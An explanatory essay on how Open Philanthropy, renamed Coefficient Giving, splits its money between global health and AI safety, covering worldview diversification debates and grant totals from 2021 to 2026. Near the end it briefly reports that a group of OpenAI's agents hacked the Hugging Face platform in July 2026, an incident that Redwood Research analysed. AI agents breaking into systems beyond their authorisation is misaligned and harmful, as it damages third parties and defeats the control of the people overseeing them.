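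In an example with invented numbers, the last $1 million spent in the first year buys either 2 units of AI progress or 10 units of health. In the second year, it buys either 4 units of AI progress or 5 of health. A funder that sticks to its budgets gives up 10 units of health for 2 of AI progress in the first year, as though a unit of AI progress were worth at least 5 units of health. In the second year, it gives up 4 units of AI progress for 5 of health, as though a unit of AI progress were worth at most 1.25 units of health. If it moved $1 million of AI spending from the first year to the second, and $1 million of health spending from the second year to the first, it would gain 2 units of AI progress and 5 of health without spending more.

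Sempere preferred to estimate the relative value of results in each cause, then divide the money so that the last dollar spent would do equal good in every cause and year. Coefficient Giving already does something like this within its global health and wellbeing work, where it describes "equalizing marginal philanthropic returns" as a main principle. Sempere acknowledged that estimates for speculative longtermist projects were still very rudimentary, but thought that better ones would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

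In the discussion of Sempere's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the problem was the fixed annual budget. A funder with only one worldview would miss the same gains if it had to spend the same amount every year. Each worldview could save money for a better year or borrow from its own future budget, which is all the example above requires. Open Philanthropy had planned in 2018 to let each bucket decide whether to spend or save, but it also wanted fairly stable budgets so its specialists could plan. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, pointed out that animal welfare groups could hardly survive if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million.

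Saving and borrowing do not capture every gain, because sometimes one worldview has unusually good grants when another does not. Ngo also favoured trades between worldviews, but warned about who sets the terms. Suppose AI risk looks more serious each year under the AI worldview, and its budget keeps borrowing from the farm animal budget, to be repaid when the risk looks less serious. The loans might never be repaid. The separate budget protects animals in case the AI worldview is badly wrong, so that worldview's own view of the risk can't be the only reason to lend. Ngo suggested tying such loans to concrete predictions about what would raise or lower concern about AI.

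Sempere also doubted that a foundation funded mainly by one person should act like a parliament. Ngo answered that one person may hold several worldviews, and that dividing the money resembles how he would settle the question in his own mind. They disagree partly about whether there is a single set of exchange rates for the funder to discover. If there isn't, better estimates can improve the trades but can't determine how much each worldview should start with.

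### What gets a share

A split also depends on which worldviews the funder considers. Critics within effective altruism have pointed out that the three Open Philanthropy listed in 2018 give weak support to global health. If the funder is confident that animals matter, the near-term money should go largely to animals. If it is confident that future people matter too, much of the rest should go to reducing the risk of extinction. Bed nets get a large share only if the funder takes seriously a view that excludes both animals and future people, which many people in the movement find implausible.

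One proposed way to fix the argument is to justify global health as the most reliable way to increase what humanity can do, since healthier people go on to help others. Global health would then have its own justification alongside animal welfare, which reduces suffering directly, and AI safety, which is unlikely to succeed but has very high stakes. But a funder that followed this reasoning strictly might make choices that most supporters of global health would reject, such as helping people who would contribute more to the economy instead of saving the poorest children, or paying for more births.

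Karnofsky had a different reason for wanting to keep the tenth set aside for "straightforward charity" whatever the worldviews implied. He said he had no fully satisfying explanation, but he trusted people more when they made real sacrifices for those in need. Other board members worried that a foundation with only ambitious, speculative projects could more easily deceive itself. These reasons support a substantial minimum, but Karnofsky thought more than half would clearly be too much if other giving seemed likely to do far more good.

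After the 2021 interview, a philosopher reviewing the foundation's methods argued that, by its own reasoning, it should consider more worldviews. Combining three theories of wellbeing, three views of how bad death is and two views about creating new people already gives 18 worldviews. The philosopher recommended using four of these within global health and wellbeing. If every worldview gets a share of the money, how a funder counts worldviews can change the split as much as any fact about malaria or AI.

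In the foundation's reply, which he signed, Berger said that a worldview was more than a set of philosophical assumptions, and that adding more worldviews made it harder to find the best grants. He conceded that the foundation had explained the idea poorly and that the case for diversification "remains undertheorized". But he was less worried about consistency than a philosopher would be, and wanted to know how a criticism would change the grants and how much good the current approach was losing. The foundation had estimated that choosing the wrong moral weights within global health and wellbeing typically lost only 2–5% of the good it could do. The philosopher suspected that the estimate was this low only because the foundation had considered a narrow range of views.

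*Worldview Diversification*, which Open Philanthropy publishes under its new name, Coefficient Giving, now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. It describes the first mainly by its preference for evidence, feedback and measurable gains. This partly answers the objection that the case for global health depends on ignoring animals and future people. The statement calls the lack of a common moral scale the most compelling reason to diversify, and accepts that the foundation will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It gives no formula for dividing the money among the worldviews.

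The new list also separates catastrophic risk from longtermism. Open Philanthropy had noted in 2018 that some work on catastrophic risks might be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. If dangerous AI is likely enough and could arrive soon enough, a funder with no interest in the far future could choose AI safety over bed nets. Uncertainty about longtermism would then no longer be a reason to hold money back from AI safety.

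## What the grants show, 2021 to 2026

Berger expected the two portfolios to end up about equal, but in 2021 most of the money still went to global health. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger reported over $400 million in grants that year. They also announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million in 2020. In 2022, total giving passed $650 million and the GiveWell allocation rose to $350 million. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reported that roughly 70% of the money through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermism. The longtermist share was at the bottom of the range he had given.

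When Open Philanthropy allocates money to GiveWell's recommendations, it sets the money aside and may make the grants a year or more later. In 2022, for example, it drew on its 2021 allocation for a $48.8 million grant to treat drinking water in Malawi.

The annual reviews for these years list AI grants but give no total. Recipients included Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for research on trends in AI and computing. AI's share was below 30%, because the longtermist figure also covers biosecurity and part of the effective altruism budget.

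### The losses of 2022

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder's Future Fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars for work on catastrophic risks.

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explained why both losses favoured the longtermist side. Most health grants do about the same good per dollar, close to the minimum Open Philanthropy accepts, so a small rise in that minimum rules out many of them. Grants on catastrophic risks vary much more, and fewer are close to the minimum. A funder with less money and a higher minimum should therefore cut health more. Open Philanthropy also assumes by default that 1% less funding in a field makes the next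 dollar there about 1% more useful. FTX's collapse more than halved the money it expected catastrophic risks to receive, so it judged that the next dollar there would do more than twice as much good.

The foundation decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants, and to cut its GiveWell funding to $100 million a year. Berger said the plans stayed within its publicly stated range, and he expected to revisit them before the end of 2026. In 2021 he had wished for better principles for setting the split. Comparing the value of the next dollar in each portfolio is a clearer method than he had then, but a funder can use it only to adjust an existing split.

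### New leaders and a change of mind

Karnofsky took leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, and Berger became sole chief executive that July. Karnofsky returned as director of AI strategy, then left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, according to Open Philanthropy's newsletter.

The man who brought AI risk into the foundation had therefore left before its AI budget began to grow quickly, and two people from the health side, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, led the expansion. Oehlsen had succeeded Berger as head of global health and wellbeing. She was later promoted to president, and in March 2025 she also took charge of the AI grants.

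Berger had also changed his mind. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected progress to slow down, but each year it had not. He was struck that people who expected very powerful AI soon had been much more accurate than he had. He could have changed his mind about the pace of technology without giving up cluster thinking or becoming more of a longtermist. He still wanted to spread the AI money over many approaches, because the foundation had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

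Berger wrote in 2024 that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now include their input. The grants therefore reflect what donors and staff could agree on, which may differ from what Berger would have chosen himself.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Berger (2025) called this pace of spending too slow in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the foundation had been slow to see that better AI models were making the research more useful, since researchers could now test their predictions of dangerous behaviour on real systems. After a call for proposals, technical safety grants more than tripled to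 $157 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives broader figures that cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training researchers and supporting new organisations. These commitments were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because he preferred that staff prioritise longer-term growth.

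That description does not mention AI governance or policy, so the figures may leave out much of that work. Open Philanthropy supported Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI before 2021, and renewed its support for both that year. Its governance team issued its first request for proposals in 2024, covering six subjects. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Without a matching total for governance, the published sums are best treated as a minimum for AI as a whole.

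### Bigger grants and fewer signatures

In 2021 Berger said the longtermist team did not know where to put its money. By early 2025 the foundation thought technical safety mainly lacked funding and talent. In September 2026 Oehlsen said the main limit was her staff's time.

Her team responded by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

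The grants also grew, and the foundation made most of its catastrophic-risk grants ever over $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Together with Tsimerman's grant, these come to over $300 million, equal to nearly a third of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

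Large grants to a few trusted groups are a sensible way to spend quickly with a small staff. But they make the portfolio depend more on a handful of judgements, and fast approval leaves less time to ask whether a grant might backfire. Berger thought in 2021 that longtermists neglected this risk. Oehlsen wrote that her team would keep turning down many proposals, even good ones.

She gave two main reasons for the hurry. The first was that she and many experts had come to think transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, perhaps within a few years. She cited rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code and the growth in AI companies' revenue. Claire Zabel now leads a team that works out what to fund if transformative AI arrives that soon, while the other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates. Oehlsen thought most of the work would be worth doing even if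 transformative AI takes longer. Short timelines also weaken Berger's 2021 case for spending on health first while the longtermists learned more. The second reason was a possible wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money that reaches them now is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

### Many donors

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to mark its growing work with donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. These donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million of the more than $1 billion in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time that outside donors had given more than $300 million in two years, mostly to global health.

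Their money makes it harder to describe the foundation's giving as a split. Berger warned in 2025 that it was increasingly wrong to picture a single funder deciding from the top, because each donor has particular causes in mind and the foundation can't move the money freely between causes. He also said the public grants database was becoming a less accurate guide, since it generally left these donors out.

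Much more money may come from the AI industry. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith this could mean around $40 billion a year in giving. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

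This money could weaken the independence of the groups that scrutinise AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on the value of the companies being scrutinised. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a new policy of giving the foundation any equity the funder receives in AI and biosecurity companies, to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. The policy covers the funder's own investments, but doesn't resolve the problem of a donor whose fortune is in AI shares.

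### The other side of the ledger

Global health funding has grown at least as dramatically. Coefficient Giving committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2023 to 2025, and GiveWell had not expected support to continue after that. In December 2025 the funder promised $175 million for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) described the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state".

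The surge no longer looked like a one-off four months later, when *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Together with the money for 2026, these commitments total $4.5 billion over three years. Reid attributed the faster giving mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend sooner, which had ranked only third among the reasons given in July.

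The main reason in July was the expectation of more money for health from Good Ventures and other donors. Coefficient Giving's models suggest that health funders do the most good when spending stays fairly even over time, so a funder that expects others to arrive later should spend more now. Reid repeated this argument in November. The foundation also halved its minimum standard for health grants in July, and will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. Many health grants are close to that standard, so health lost the most when the foundation had less money in 2022 and gains the most now that it expects more.

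In July, AI was a secondary reason for faster spending on global health. If people manage transformative AI safely, it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid, so a funder with a fixed health budget should spend it sooner. Expecting transformative AI soon can therefore favour faster spending on bed nets as well as on AI safety.

Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health portfolio, disagreed about one argument for the surge. GiveWell's grants are safer and rest on stronger evidence than most of the foundation's policy and research grants, and Berger saw them as "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification". Reid thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounted for this.

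Other health programmes are growing too. In September Coefficient Giving and several donors launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts in foreign aid. Coefficient Giving also said it was significantly increasing its grants for farm animal welfare in 2026, though it gave no total. A smaller programme, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*, connects the two halves of the foundation. The 2026 call offers $10–30 million for work on global health in an era of transformative AI, including how poorer countries could adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets. It excludes projects that simply build AI tools for health.

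### How close is it to half?

| Year | Total giving | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Allocated to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over $400M | – | – | $300M |
| 2022 | over $650M | – | – | $350M |
| 2023 | over $750M | – | – | about $100M |
| 2024 | about $650M | $168M | $30M | about $100M |
| 2025 | over $1B | $351M | $65M | about $100M |
| 2026 | about $2B expected | over $1B expected | over $150M by September | $1B |

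The 2024 total is an estimate, calculated from Berger's statement that giving rose by over 50% in 2025. On these figures, AI and biosecurity received about 30% of the money in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Good Ventures probably gave a larger share of its own money to AI. If none of the other donors' $200 million in 2025 went to AI or biosecurity, those two causes received about half of Good Ventures' money that year.

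The 2026 split depends on what counts as giving. Measured by commitments, AI and biosecurity should get at least $1.15 billion, compared with $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. If everything else stays at its 2025 level of roughly $500 million, AI and biosecurity will get about 43% of the total. Their share would fall below 30% only if everything else rose to nearly $1.7 billion.

By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had made only $373.4 million in grants on GiveWell's advice in 2026, little more than a third of the $1 billion allocated. Counting those grants instead of the full allocation raises the share for AI and biosecurity to about 57% and brings the total close to the $2 billion that Smith reported. Actual payments will differ from these figures because some grants, such as Epoch's, cover several years.

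All these estimates fall within Berger's range, but that is a fairly weak test because the range is wide. He was also describing a long-run division of the money, and 2026 is a year of unusually fast spending on both sides. The balance could move back towards health soon. If half of the malaria money is paid out in 2027, GiveWell's recommendations will receive $2.5 billion that year. With another $500 million for the foundation's other programmes, AI and biosecurity would need about $1.3 billion to keep a 30% share and $3 billion to reach half.

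### Whether the grants worked

Oehlsen called the dollar figures a proxy, a sign that her team was finding more opportunities it liked. They don't measure how much safer AI has become. Berger told Smith that the early AI bets "have aged really well and look quite prescient". Rapid progress in AI bears out the prediction that it would matter a great deal, but the grants may still have done little to reduce the danger.

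Some grantees have clearly become useful. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 in each of several cohorts a year. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025, counts it among the foundation's best early grants. The figures show that MATS produces safety researchers, but not how much those researchers have reduced the risk.

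Redwood Research is a more direct example. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger said this kind of expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Redwood gave OpenAI and the public an independent account of a real failure, but only after the breach had happened.

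Health grants are easier to check than AI grants, but their main reported result is still an estimate. Coefficient Giving says its GiveWell grants have saved over 100,000 lives, a figure based on GiveWell's models, which combine trial results with assumptions about each programme. The foundation has no comparable way to estimate how many lives its AI grants have saved.

The policy record is more mixed. In 2023 grantees contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and an organised lobby against regulation emerged, stronger than Berger had expected. He wondered whether safety advocates had helped to provoke this opposition by overreaching.
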